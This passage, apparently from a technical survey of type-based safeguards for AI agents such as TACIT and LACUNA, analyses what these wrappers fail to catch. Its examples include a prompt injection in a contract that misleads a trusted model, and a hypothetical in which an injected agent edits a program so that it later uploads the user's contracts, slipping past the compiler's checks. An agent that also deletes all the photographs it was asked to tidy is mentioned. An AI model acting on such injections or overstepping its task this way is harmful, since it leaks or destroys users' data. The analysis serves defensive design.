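An airline agent on τ²-bench can call `cancelReservation`, which takes a reservation number as text. The compiler accepts any number, including another passenger's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a program with correct types can still use the wrong tool or return a plausible wrong answer. LACUNA prompts the model to try again only when its code fails to compile, so it runs code with these mistakes without detecting them.

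VirtusLab gives the example of an agent that, when asked to tidy up some photographs, deletes them all. A policy could withhold the right to delete, but then the agent could not remove duplicates. More detailed types would help in some cases, and Zhao and colleagues suggest types that state properties of a value, such as a number within certain limits. A developer could use one to cap a refund, but it would not show whether the customer deserved it.

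The wrapper does not prevent false answers either. A prompt injection in a contract can still mislead TACIT's trusted model, just as it could mislead Willison's quarantined model.

### Programs the agent leaves behind

When TACIT's agent repaired software for SWE-bench Lite, it changed files with a function called `write`, which takes text. The compiler checked that the agent had access to the file. It did not check the text, because Scala's type system does not distinguish a string containing program code from any other string. Developers would normally run the repaired program later, on their own computers and with their own permissions.

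Suppose an injection causes the agent to edit a program so that it uploads the user's contracts every time it starts. The agent's own code breaks no rules, since it reads and writes only permitted files. The upload happens days later, when the edited program runs, and TACIT does not check that program. ELBA's `writeRIO` and LACUNA's file functions have the same limit. A label could mark the new file as untrusted, but it has no effect once someone opens the file with ordinary software.

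This problem is smaller when the agent's programs stay inside the system. A LACUNA agent can define a function for later agents to use, and the compiler checks that function like any other code. A host could also require agents to write scripts in a restricted language, then run those scripts in its own sandbox. But most users of programming agents want changes to an existing program in Python, JavaScript or C. They have to review those changes or confine the finished program, as they would with a stranger's code.
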